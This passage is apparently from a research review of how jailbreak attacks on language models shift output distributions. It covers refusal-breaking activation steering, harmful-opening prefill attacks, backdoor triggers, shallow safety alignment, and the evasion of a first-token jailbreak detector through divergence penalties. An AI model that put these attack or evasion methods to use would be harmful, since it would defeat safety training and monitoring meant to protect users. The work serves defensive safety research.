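A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average for the steered model's current output. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so that average keeps rising. It eventually exceeds the M of most tokens, and their probability starts to fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this rise and fall a "bump". Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining, and they end up with all the probability.

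Suppose that in the earlier three-outcome example, M has the invented values of 0 for refusing, 2 for complying and 4 for nonsense, such as endlessly repeating one word typical of the steering direction.

| α | Refuse | Comply | Nonsense | KL(attacked‖clean), nats | Minimum for that chance of complying, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
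| 2 | 0.097 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 2.67 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.196 | 0.799 | 5.45 | 0.04 |

Compliance peaks between strengths 1 and 2, while divergence keeps rising with strength. Most of the divergence at strength 1 is the minimum required for the attack to succeed, but nearly all of it at strength 3 is excess. If an attacker kept increasing the strength, the model would go from refusing to complying to producing nonsense, which would diverge the most.

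This depends on nonsense having the highest M. If compliance had the highest M, success would keep rising as steering got stronger. The theory therefore allows the pattern in the sweep but does not require it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability of the target concept's tokens keeps rising along an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. Their experiments on eleven models mostly agreed, except where punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated. Under very strong steering towards depression, the most likely tokens included "sadness" and "despair". A text made of such words expresses the concept but doesn't answer a request. High steering strength may therefore reduce the model's ability to respond to the request rather than its tendency towards harm.

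Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a related limit for real transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. These networks rescale their activations before using them, so a large enough steering vector outweighs everything else, and the next-token prediction no longer depends on the prompt. Divergence then levels off, and the model cannot answer the request. The near-empty responses in the sweep by Cao and colleagues look like an approach to this limit, though neither study tested that.

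The theory also predicts that the bump peaks at different strengths for different contexts. Even the best single strength in a sweep over 313 requests would then be too weak for some and too strong for others. Choosing a strength for each request might allow more successes with less damage.

### What a small push costs

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured next-token probabilities and the steered models' cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text, meaning how badly they predicted it. Neither is the KL divergence from a clean run on a harmful request. But if the model has learned its training data perfectly, as the theory assumes, the rise in cross-entropy on that data is exactly KL(clean‖attacked), averaged over contexts. For weak steering they prove that it is approximately

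½ α² × the average variance of M

so doubling a small push quadruples its cost. In the experiments, cross-entropy rose in this way near zero and flattened out at high strengths.

The result is a case of a general rule. Before computing probabilities, a model gives each token a raw score. If a small perturbation changes the score of token y by s(y), then at that position

KL(attacked‖clean) ≈ ½ × the variance of s

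with the variance taken over the clean run's probabilities. KL(clean‖attacked) has the same approximation, so the choice of direction stops mattering for very small changes. Raising every score equally costs nothing, since the probabilities stay the same. In the invented example, the rule gives 0.0019 nats at strength 0.1, where the exact figure is 0.0021. At strength 1 it gives 0.19, less than half the exact 0.47.

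The minimum divergence has a small-change version as well, (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), where p and q are the chances of a harmful answer before and after. Suppose that one token decides whether the answer will be harmful. Dividing the minimum by the total then shows what share of the divergence the attack needs:

share needed ≈ (correlation between s and the harmful outcome)²

A direction produces no excess divergence if it raises the scores of all the tokens that lead to harmful answers, and no others, by the same amount. If a direction's effect on the scores has a correlation of only 0.1 with the outcome, 99% of the divergence is excess. In the invented example, about 96% of the divergence is needed when steering is very weak. Direction therefore determines what share of the divergence is excess when the perturbation is small, but a larger perturbation can produce a lot of excess even in a direction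 that produced little at first.

### Choosing a strength that keeps the text readable

Strong steering wrecks the output, so many researchers set a limit on incoherence before choosing a strength. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow area. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into simpler features, and steered along those that had changed most. For each of 40 candidate features, they tried 15 strengths, from 5% to 75% of the typical size of an activation, and reported the misalignment score at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of responses incoherent.

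The researchers considered only steering strengths that kept at least 90% of responses coherent, which is a sensible way to find out how much harm a feature can do in a model that still works. But this hides failures, because a feature that causes misaligned text only at strengths that garble most of the output gets a low score, as does a feature that does nothing. Since every reported success had to meet the coherence threshold, results like these cannot show that successful steering preserves coherence.

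A 10% limit would exclude strengths 3 and 5 from the sweep by Cao and colleagues, because 80% and 99% of responses at those strengths failed the coherence test. This would remove the part of the curve where success falls, so success would seem only to increase with strength.

Before scoring, Wang and colleagues also redrew any answer that was off-topic, garbled, absurd or a refusal. They wanted the score to reflect real malice, and a normal model answers most of their questions harmlessly. In a jailbreak study, the same step would remove the most common kind of failure and inflate the success rate.

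*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* selects the layer and strength that most increase the desired trait while keeping coherence at 90% or more of the well-behaved model's level. The steering is a defence, meant to restore honesty or compassion when a malicious system prompt instructs the model to be dishonest or dismissive. In one test on Llama-3.3-70B, adding a fixed vector raised the honesty score from 24 to 75 and lowered coherence only from 94 to 89.

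That study also measured how unlikely the steered responses were under the unsteered model with a benign system prompt. For most methods, the responses were most likely near the selected strength, so the most effective steering also produced the most natural text. With the fixed honesty vector, responses became less likely at higher strengths, but the researchers still selected the second-highest of the five strengths they tried.

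The general pattern appears to support the hypothesis largely because of the choice of reference distribution. The steering aimed at honest or compassionate answers, and the reference was a model instructed to give them, so success brought the output closer to the reference almost by definition. For a jailbreak, the reference is the clean run, which usually refuses, so success moves the output away from it. The experiments also measured cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, which is not a substitute for KL divergence.

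Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing a steering strength in two steps. Researchers would first discard the strengths at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt. From the rest, they would pick the one that best expresses the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a set limit. This replaces a judge's opinion of coherence with something closer to a limit on divergence. The results would still omit the failed settings unless the researchers published the whole sweep.

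### Sharp directions and flat ones

A perturbation's effect depends on its direction as well as its strength. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) split steering vectors into parts according to how sensitive the model's output is to each. They took the probability of a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as the "I" that opens many refusals, and calculated how sharply the negative logarithm of that probability curves as the steering vector changes in each direction. A tiny step in a sharp direction can change the output greatly, while a step in a flat direction hardly changes it.

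The curvature has two components. The first extends the variance rule above to every direction, giving the variance of the changes in token scores that any small step produces. The second arises because the model's later layers respond nonlinearly to a step. Azizi and colleagues say the first typically dominates. To the extent that it does, the sharp directions are those in which next-token KL divergence grows fastest.

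Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviours at three layers each. In each of these 36 combinations, the largest curvature they estimated was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. If divergence varied in the same proportion, a step in the sharpest direction could cause the same divergence as a step 7 to 61 times as long in the flattest. The length of a steering vector is therefore a poor predictor of how far the output will move.

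The sharp part made up only 1% to 5% of the squared length of ordinary steering vectors. Removing it barely changed the vector's direction or length, yet it improved the steered text in all 25 tests that Azizi and colleagues ran. The effect was greatest for refusal. A vector meant to strengthen refusal in Qwen2.5-7B instead lowered the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. Without its sharp part, the same vector raised the rate to between 88% and 98%.

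However, in one test of whether Llama-3.1-8B would correct a user's misconception, removing 25 directions instead of five made the vector worse than the original.

The paper's claim that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations is weaker than it sounds, because it means only that steering along them left the undesired token more likely than the desired one for more than half of the inputs. The share ranged from 53% to 100%. Random directions had this effect on 60% to 86% of inputs in most combinations. The refusal results for Llama (100% at every layer) and Qwen (97% to 99%) are clearly higher than that, but many of the others are not.

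Unlike the other steering studies here, this one measured KL divergence between steered and unsteered models, on 30 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the sharp part of the steering vector reduced the divergence to between a quarter and a third of its previous level at each position in the response. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the sharp part, which accounts for 2.6% of the vector's squared length, caused essentially all of the divergence, because it produced about as much alone as the whole vector did. But they rescaled the sharp part before testing it alone. If they restored it to the full length of the vector, the perturbation in the sharp directions was about six times as large as it is in the whole vector. The reduction after removal is more trustworthy because it doesn't involve rescaling.

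### Jailbreaking with and without the sharp part

Azizi and colleagues also reversed the refusal vector to test whether it would work as a jailbreak. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 50 harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B on 100, and used a judge model to classify the responses as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal.

| Model | Steering | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
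| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 2% | 4% | 94% |
| | Whole vector | 56% | 12% | 24% |
| | Sharp part alone | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| | Sharp part removed | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 2% | 6% | 92% |
| | Whole vector | 2% | 31% | 67% |
| | Sharp part alone | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | Sharp part removed | 3% | 37% | 60% |

On Qwen, steering with the sharp part alone produced one fully compliant response out of 50, no more than the unsteered model did. Refusals fell from 94% to 58%, but Azizi and colleagues describe the 20 partial answers as incoherent, and the printed examples go back and forth between refusing and engaging. This is the kind of perturbation the hypothesis describes, which disturbs the model and weakens refusal without producing a usable answer.

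The test gives good evidence that the jailbreak did not need the sharp part, but very little evidence that removing it helped. The whole vector produced 28 fully compliant responses and the sharp part alone produced one, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. Removing the sharp part raised the count from 28 to 33, but that difference of ten percentage points has a standard error of about ten, so it could easily be due to chance. The results for the whole vector add up to only 92%, which leaves four responses unaccounted for. If all four were compliant, the whole vector's count would be 32, against 33 without the sharp part.

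Scoring or strength may also have a large effect on the measured refusal rate. In another test at the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues reversed the refusal vector at a higher strength and recorded 68% refusals, compared with 24% here. That test detected refusals mainly by matching stock phrases.

Llama is a weaker case, because no version of the vector really jailbroke it. Full compliance stayed between 0% and 3%. Partial compliance rose from 6% to 31% with the whole vector and 37% without the sharp part, but the difference between 31% and 37% is also about the size of its standard error. With the sharp part alone, the judge labelled every response a refusal. In the examples, the model repeats the same refusal sentence in a loop. These responses were both refusals and broken output, but the label recorded only the refusal. A study that used such labels to separate surviving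 refusals from broken output would wrongly group these attacks with the surviving refusals, and would then find that some surviving refusals diverge a great deal from the clean run.

Sharp directions could, mathematically, still be useful for jailbreaking. A successful attack has to move the output by at least the minimum divergence, so a small step along a perfectly flat direction could not succeed, and a direction that efficiently replaced refusals with answers could itself be sharp. The finding that the sharp parts of these vectors mostly added noise is empirical and comes from two small models. Azizi and colleagues also calculated the curvature at a third of the strength they used for the jailbreaks, and acknowledge that the approximation may fail under stronger steering.

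The main gap is that Azizi and colleagues did not measure divergence during the jailbreak test. They found the clearest reduction in divergence on Llama, using a separate set of 30 prompts, while nearly all the successful jailbreaks were on Qwen. If the hypothesis is right, the 33 successful jailbreaks on Qwen with the sharp part removed should diverge less from their clean runs than the 20 incoherent answers produced by the sharp part alone. Checking this would require only the saved responses and a second pass through the model with and without steering.

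## Why the first tokens of a response carry most of the change

A second pass through the model gives a divergence for every token, so it can also show where in a response a perturbation has its effect. Xiong and colleagues measured this on steered models and found that divergence from the unsteered model peaked in the first few tokens, then settled at a lower level. This is probably because the opening words usually determine whether the model refuses or answers. Once a response has begun as an answer, the clean model would continue it in much the same way, so later tokens diverge less.

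### Steering for harmless purposes

Xiong and colleagues studied steering that a developer might add to make a product more useful, rather than to break refusal. They tested three small open models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. To build a compliance vector, they paired 100 ordinary instructions with the openings of refusals and helpful replies, then extracted the direction that separates the two. To build a formatting vector, they compared instructions with and without a request for JSON, a structured data format.

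Both vectors achieved their purpose, but both also made the models less safe. In Llama-2, JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON output from 61% to 74% and the share of plain HarmBench requests that drew a harmful answer from 0% to 11.5%. In Llama-3, compliance steering raised the share of harmful answers to these requests from 2% to 38.5%. Steering also helped three automated attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request based on the model's replies. The table gives their success rates on Llama-2.

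| Attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance steering | JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The CoP increases are too large to be chance. The others are less certain, since PAIR's rise from 10% to 14% amounts to two more successes.

To measure divergence, Xiong and colleagues ran Llama-3 and Gemma on the 125 harmful answers from Mistral and, for comparison, on answers to ordinary instructions. With both vectors, divergence in both models peaked early, especially on harmful prompts, then quickly fell to a stable level.

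The small divergence at later tokens can still add up. If each of 400 later tokens added 0.02 nats, their total would be 8 nats, which could exceed the total from the opening tokens.

An early peak can also appear when the model refuses almost as often as before. JSON steering produced one in Llama-3, but the refusal rate on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, fell only from 25% to 23%. A JSON reply normally starts with a bracket, so the first token changes whether or not the content is harmful.

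The minimum divergence can be used to check how much of the peak an attack needs. If the rise from 2% to 38.5% is a rise in the chance that a sampled response is harmful, the average divergence per response must be at least 0.85 nats. We can't get the total to compare with this minimum from the curves, because they follow Mistral's text.

### How an opening settles the rest

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how much the opening matters by choosing the first words of the response. They began with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training, and found that these models usually complete a refusal that has already begun. Llama-2-7B's base model answered 68.6% of harmful requests harmfully. When the researchers started its response with a few words of refusal, the rate fell to between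 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words.

The reverse also holds, though less completely. A compliant opening makes a harmful answer much more likely but does not guarantee one. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered these requests harmfully on its own. When its response began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it answered harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with the first 40 tokens, 57.0%. The remaining responses may have returned to refusal or become harmless in some other way.

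A fixed opening is also the simplest case of divergence concentrated at the start. The fixed tokens have a probability of one in the attacked run, so the divergence over them is minus the logarithm of their probability in the clean run. An opening that the clean model would write once in 10,000 attempts has a divergence of 9.2 nats. After the opening, nothing perturbs the model, so the divergence is exactly zero.

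For attacks that do not fix the opening, theory shows where the minimum divergence must fall. Let h be the clean model's chance of ending up with a harmful answer, given the text so far. The cheapest attack that always succeeds multiplies each token's clean probability by the ratio of h after that token to h before it. Its divergence at each position is therefore

average increase in ln h at that position

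where the average is over texts the attacked run writes. These increases add up to ln(1/p), the cost of certainty from the earlier table.

Suppose the clean chance of harm is 0.001 and a five-token opening raises it to 0.42, roughly the figure Qi and colleagues measured. The opening then accounts for ln(0.42/0.001), or 6.04 nats, of the divergence, and the rest of the response accounts for 0.87. This calculation treats all requests as identical, which they are not, but it shows why an efficient attack would diverge mostly in the opening tokens and still need to diverge a little later on.

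Qi and colleagues also measured the divergence caused by a real attack token by token, as in the chain rule. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, sampled responses from the fine-tuned model, and computed KL(attacked‖clean) at each token of those responses. After six training steps, attack success had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the early tokens had diverged much more than the later ones.

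### Why safety training acts on the opening

Evidence that training changes few tokens predates the work on jailbreaks. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had each chat model answer 1,000 varied instructions, then checked how highly the base model it came from ranked each token of the answer. For Llama-2, the chat model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

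Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three predictions. Many of these were stylistic or safety-related, such as "However" and "cannot". KL divergence between the paired models fell as the response went on.

Qi and colleagues also measured divergence between safety-trained and base models along harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, and found it much higher in the first few tokens. They named this "shallow safety alignment" and traced it to the training data. People who write example responses rarely start a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, so if the model always opens with a refusal, there is almost never a harmful continuation to penalise.

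Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain this mathematically in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They measured the probability that base Llama models assigned to each correct next token in refusals and harmful answers. In both, it started low, rose sharply after the first few positions, and levelled off at around 0.5. A model that already predicts a token confidently learns little from being trained on it, so most of the learning happens in the first few tokens. The proof assumes that this probability is close to 1 for later tokens, not 0.5, so it explains the general tendency but not the exact curve.

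*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive training signals from much more of the response.

A perturbation also causes more divergence where the clean model is less confident. By the variance rule from the steering experiments, the same small push causes about 25 times as much divergence where the model is split evenly between two tokens as where it is 99% sure of one. Some early peak is therefore likely even on harmless prompts, because there are many reasonable ways to begin a response. On harmful prompts, the clean model is confident about how to begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests that Qi and colleagues tried. The higher peak on harmful prompts more likely comes from overturning a refusal.

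Training can move the peak in divergence or spread it out. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. Divergence between its safety-trained and unaligned versions builds during the assessment, peaks near the token that records the decision, and then fades. Measuring only the first few tokens of such a model's response would miss the peak.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as much in total as DPO, a standard method of training on preferred and rejected responses. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 on the study's scale, compared with 3.3 for DPO, so the gain extended past the opening.

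### How the measuring window changes the result

When divergence peaks early, summarizing it with a single number is risky. In the invented example below, three attacked responses each diverge by 4 nats at the first token and by 0.5 nats at each of the next nine. After that, each token adds 0.01 nats, except that one response breaks down and adds 2 nats per token from the 201st onwards.

| Response | First token, nats | Mean of first 10 | Mean of whole response | Total, nats |
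|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer, 400 tokens | 4.0 | 0.85 | 0.031 | 12.4 |
| Compliant opening, then refusal, 100 tokens | 4.0 | 0.85 | 0.094 | 9.4 |
| Compliant opening, then nonsense, 400 tokens | 4.0 | 0.85 | 1.026 | 410.4 |

The 4-nat change nearly disappears when averaged over the whole harmful answer. Measuring only the first token gives all three responses the same score, although only one is a successful jailbreak. The whole-response mean and total both reveal the breakdown.

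The late refusal is harder to detect at any window length. Given the same compliant opening, the clean model might also switch to refusing, so the switch can add almost nothing to the divergence. The late refusal's mean is higher in the table only because the response is shorter, so distinguishing it from a harmful answer requires a reader or a judge model.

Repetitive nonsense can also score low, because a clean model given the same loop may predict that it continues. The 2 nats per token in the example may therefore be too high for some broken responses.

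Harmful content can also begin partway through a response. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. More than 75% of these attempts produced harmful output on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. All the divergence in this attack falls on the inserted words, so if they come after the tenth token, the divergence measured over the first ten tokens is zero even when the jailbreak succeeds.

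### Defences at the opening and beyond it

The simplest remedy is to stop the perturbation from favouring compliant openings on harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their compliance vector from a mixture of ordinary instructions paired with helpful replies and harmful ones paired with refusals. On plain requests, Llama-3's harmful-answer rate was 36% with the original vector, 5% with the new one and 4% without steering. Under the CoP attack, the rates were 93%, 76% and 73%. The new vector removed nearly all the risk that steering had added, but left the model about as vulnerable to CoP as it was without steering.

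Qi and colleagues instead trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from a bad start, using examples that began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. This training increased divergence from the base model on later tokens and cut the success rate of attacks that fix the first 40 tokens of the response from 57.0% to 4.5%. Attacks with an optimised suffix still worked on 19.0% of requests from one benchmark, down from 65.6%. The model also became slightly less useful in general, with its win rate on ordinary instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

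One defence protects the opening of a response during later fine-tuning by penalising changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to the rest. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. The model still learned most harmless tasks about as well with the penalty, but its accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 37.4% rather than 41.7%.

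How well recovery training works depends on where the harmful text appears. Lyu and colleagues found that attacks using 25-token harmful openings succeeded 3.8% of the time against a model trained to recover from harmful openings. When the same amount of harmful text appeared partway through a refusal, the success rate rose to 18.4%. Training on harmful text at varied positions cut the 18.4% rate to 2.7%, while attacks with fixed openings succeeded 6.5% of the time.

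Long harmful openings are difficult for recovery training too. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma model whose response already began with 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The model refused at most 1.3% of the time without recovery training and between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time with it, depending on the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens. These tests counted only stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would miss refusals that came later or were worded unusually.

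Zhang and colleagues' defence creates a new start partway through a response. At intervals, it inserts the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and checks whether the model now refuses. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at those tokens. It came close to 100% across the open models tested, with few false alarms on harmless tasks.

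### Training on the model's own early decisions

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses KL divergence to find and correct the decisive tokens. Its method, OPSA, makes two copies of a model and gives only one, the "teacher", an extra instruction that encourages safe behaviour. The other copy, the "student", writes a response, both copies predict each token in it, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. On harmless requests, a different instruction encourages the teacher to help, which discourages needless refusals.

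OPSA applies this training to the whole response, but the two copies diverge most at the start. On 500 harmful requests to Qwen3-0.6B, divergence spiked within the first ten tokens and declined after the thirtieth. Divergence was especially high for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here".

The main comparison is with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trains on fixed safe responses the model wrote in advance. Across five models, OPSA raised a combined score for safety and avoiding needless refusals by an average of 4.0 points, and reasoning scores by 3.0 points. The table shows average attack success on 159 harmful behaviours.

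| Model | Fixed openings: original / ThinkSafe / OPSA | PAIR: original / ThinkSafe / OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% / 5.7% / 2.3% | 49.5% / 25.8% / 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% / 3.8% / 0.0% | 41.3% / 22.0% / 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% / 0.2% / 0.0% | 29.8% / 8.6% / 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2% / 14.3% / 3.6% | 48.8% / 34.8% / 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6% / 8.2% / 0.4% | 44.4% / 18.0% / 20.5% |

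OPSA did better than ThinkSafe against fixed openings on every model, as one might expect given that its training signal is concentrated in the early tokens. It did worse on three of the five models against PAIR, which can change the whole request after each failure. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded on only 0.7% of attempts against the OPSA-trained Qwen3-8B, but at least one attempt succeeded for 61.6% of the behaviours.

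High divergence does not always mark a safety decision. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the same kind of teacher and student and found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total KL divergence. Of those tokens, 71% involved punctuation, common words, task-specific wording or a change in confidence about the same word. The extra safety instruction had changed the teacher's style as well as its willingness to answer. Some early peaks in a study of jailbreaks could likewise reflect changes in style rather than a change from refusal to compliance.

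Liu and colleagues trained only on tokens that signalled a turn towards refusal, a check for risk or an explicit warning. They also shortened the student's responses early in training, because the teacher became less able to steer a response back to safety as its unsafe opening grew longer. On Qwen3-1.7B, the method used about seven tokens per example, compared with OPSA's 797. The average rate of safe responses rose from 88.7% to 91.2%, and needless refusals fell from 10.6% to 6.2%. Safety also improved on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but needless refusals rose from 12.6% to 14.6%.

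## Studies that compare successful and failed attacks

No published study appears to have run successful and failed jailbreaks on the same requests and compared how far each group's outputs diverge from their clean runs. That comparison would test the hypothesis directly. Without it, the hypothesis rests on indirect evidence.

Some studies cover only one side of the comparison. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) attacked seven versions of a tiny model trained on simple stories, searching for nonsense prompts that would produce a chosen continuation. They measured KL(clean‖attacked) only for the attacks that worked, because they considered the failures unhelpful for judging an attack's quality.

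In six of the versions, 83% to 96% of attacks succeeded, and the successes diverged by 2.19 to 2.47 on average. In the seventh, only 0.8% succeeded, and those diverged by an average of 54.19. These figures compare models with each other rather than successful attacks with failed ones, and none of the models had learned to refuse anything.

*Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (Nguyen and Zhu, 2026) measures safety as the largest KL divergence between clean and attacked outputs that a stealthy embedding attack can cause, regardless of whether the attack succeeds. Nguyen and Zhu applied the measure to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, two small models that predate refusal training. Because any large change in output counts as dangerous, a model that an attack can make produce gibberish may score worse than one that it can make produce a harmful answer.

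### Backdoors measured from two references

A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers can compare answering and refusing fairly cleanly by giving such a model harmful requests with and without the trigger. Two studies made this comparison and got opposite results.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) measured how far a backdoored model's predictions for the first token of its response diverged between sets of prompts, using the median KL divergence over 1,000 random draws. The predictions for harmful prompts were much closer to those for benign prompts when the harmful prompts included the backdoor trigger. The model usually began refusals with "Sorry", but often began replies to triggered and benign prompts with "Sure". The researchers had hoped that divergence would reveal the backdoor, but concluded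 that it was not a reliable signal.

The hypothesis predicts this order, but the order arises because the reference prompts are ones the model answers, not because of any loss of coherence.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, ran each harmful request with and without the trigger and measured the divergence between the two runs. After a defence cut the success rate of an existing backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B from 97.1% to 14.4%, the divergence also fell considerably. They call this an empirical association and warn against reading it as evidence that the change in divergence removed the backdoor.

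One change in behaviour can produce both results, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the model either refuses or complies with each prompt. It refuses 2% of benign prompts and 90% of harmful ones, and a successful attack lowers the refusal rate on harmful prompts to 10%.

| | Chance of refusal | Divergence from clean run, nats | Divergence from benign average, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
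| Attack with no effect | 0.9 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Successful attack | 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.08 |

The successful attack diverges more from the clean run than the failed one does, but far less from the benign average, so the two backdoor studies don't contradict each other. Both compare answers with refusals, so neither shows how far an attack diverges when it fails by making the model incoherent.

### A detector that reads the first five tokens

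The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from Candogan and colleagues, who found that successful jailbreaks change the opening of a response enough for a simple program to recognise them. Their detector, Single Pass Detection, takes the model's 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in its response and records the negative logarithm of each token's probability. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of examples, uses these 250 numbers to label the prompt as attacked or benign.

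Two observations led to the method. Attacks tended to lower the model's raw token scores, and they made the first token harder to predict. With a benign prompt, one or two candidates for that token usually had most of the probability, while an attacked prompt spread it over more candidates.

The table shows the share of attacks the detector caught and its false alarms on two sets of ordinary questions. GCG optimises a suffix automatically, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request.

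| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 99.75% | 100% | not tested | 0% and 0.25% |
| Vicuna | 99% | 95.75% | 79.3% | 11.65% and 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 98% | not tested | 7.6% and 13% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 100% | not tested | 9% and 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.25% | not tested | 71% | 10.8% and 16.5% |

OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, so for the GPT models the detector used fewer tokens per position but more positions. The GPT-4 figures come from 40 attacks.

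Candogan and colleagues removed every failed attack from both the training and the test data, so these results show only that successful jailbreaks look different from ordinary questions. The detector might flag failed attacks just as often as successful ones, or more often.

The detector can also be accurate when the KL divergence is small. If a token's probability falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the detector's input for that token changes by 4.6, but the change adds less than 0.0001 nats to the divergence. KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, while the detector uses all 50 tokens as inputs. This could explain how it separated attacked from benign prompts so well on Llama 2 even though their distances from the benign average overlapped.

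On Vicuna, a detector trained on one kind of attack mostly failed to recognise others. After training on GCG alone, it caught 98% of GCG attacks, 5% of PAIR attacks and no AutoDAN attacks. After training on AutoDAN alone, it caught 98.5% of AutoDAN attacks and no GCG or PAIR attacks. It did better on related methods. Training on PAIR was enough to catch 84% of attacks from PAP, which also uses a language model to write persuasive prompts. These results suggest that distance from normal output is not enough to identify an attack, and that different kinds of successful jailbreak change the output in different ways.

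The detector relies on more than a compliant opening such as "Sure", which many attacks try to elicit. Candogan and colleagues instructed Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless questions with "Sure, here is". Vicuna did so 96.5% of the time, yet the false alarm rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%.

The detector's false alarm rate depended partly on which harmless prompts were in its training data. Candogan and colleagues tested it on programming tasks, which were missing from that data, and on Vicuna it flagged 67.6% of them as attacks. Adding 200 such tasks to the training data reduced this to 8.6%. On Llama 2, the false alarm rate was 0.2% even without the extra examples.

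### Attacks with a penalty on divergence

Candogan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could keep Llama 2's output looking normal. They added a divergence penalty to GCG, so that the search optimized for both a harmful answer and closeness to the average output for benign prompts.

The ordinary attack usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps. In the plotted example, it succeeded at step 25, and divergence from the benign average rose during the attack. The penalised attack never succeeded within 500 steps on any harmful behaviour in the dataset, with two random seeds tried for each. In its plotted example, both parts of the objective improved at first, then began to oscillate after about 200 steps.

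Candogan and colleagues suggest that harmful answers are inherently unnatural for the model, so it would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to produce one with a normal-looking distribution. If they are right, a successful attack has to change the output conspicuously, which casts serious doubt on the hypothesis.

Their own figures cast doubt on the stronger version of this explanation. Successful ordinary attacks fell within the range for harmless questions, and the closest of them were about as near to the benign average as a typical harmless question. So some outputs were both harmful and near the average, but the penalised search failed to find them. This seems more like a limit of the search than of the model, though the penalty clearly made the search harder.

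The failures from the search that penalised divergence were 0.1 to 0.5 from the average, and the successes from the search without that penalty were 0.2 to 0.5, so the two ranges overlapped almost completely. The failures diverged no more than the successes, but the penalty alone could explain any tendency for them to diverge less.

The KL values are also hard to interpret, because Candogan and colleagues describe the test without giving the direction of the divergence or the number of tokens it covers.

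### Compliance and refusal words over time

Park, Park and colleagues (2026) include failed attacks in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. They ran three attacks on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. One attack used GCG suffixes, one built up to the request over several conversation turns, and one, DeepInception, put the request in a fixed template. A judge model classified 285 of the 720 attempts as successful and 435 as failed.

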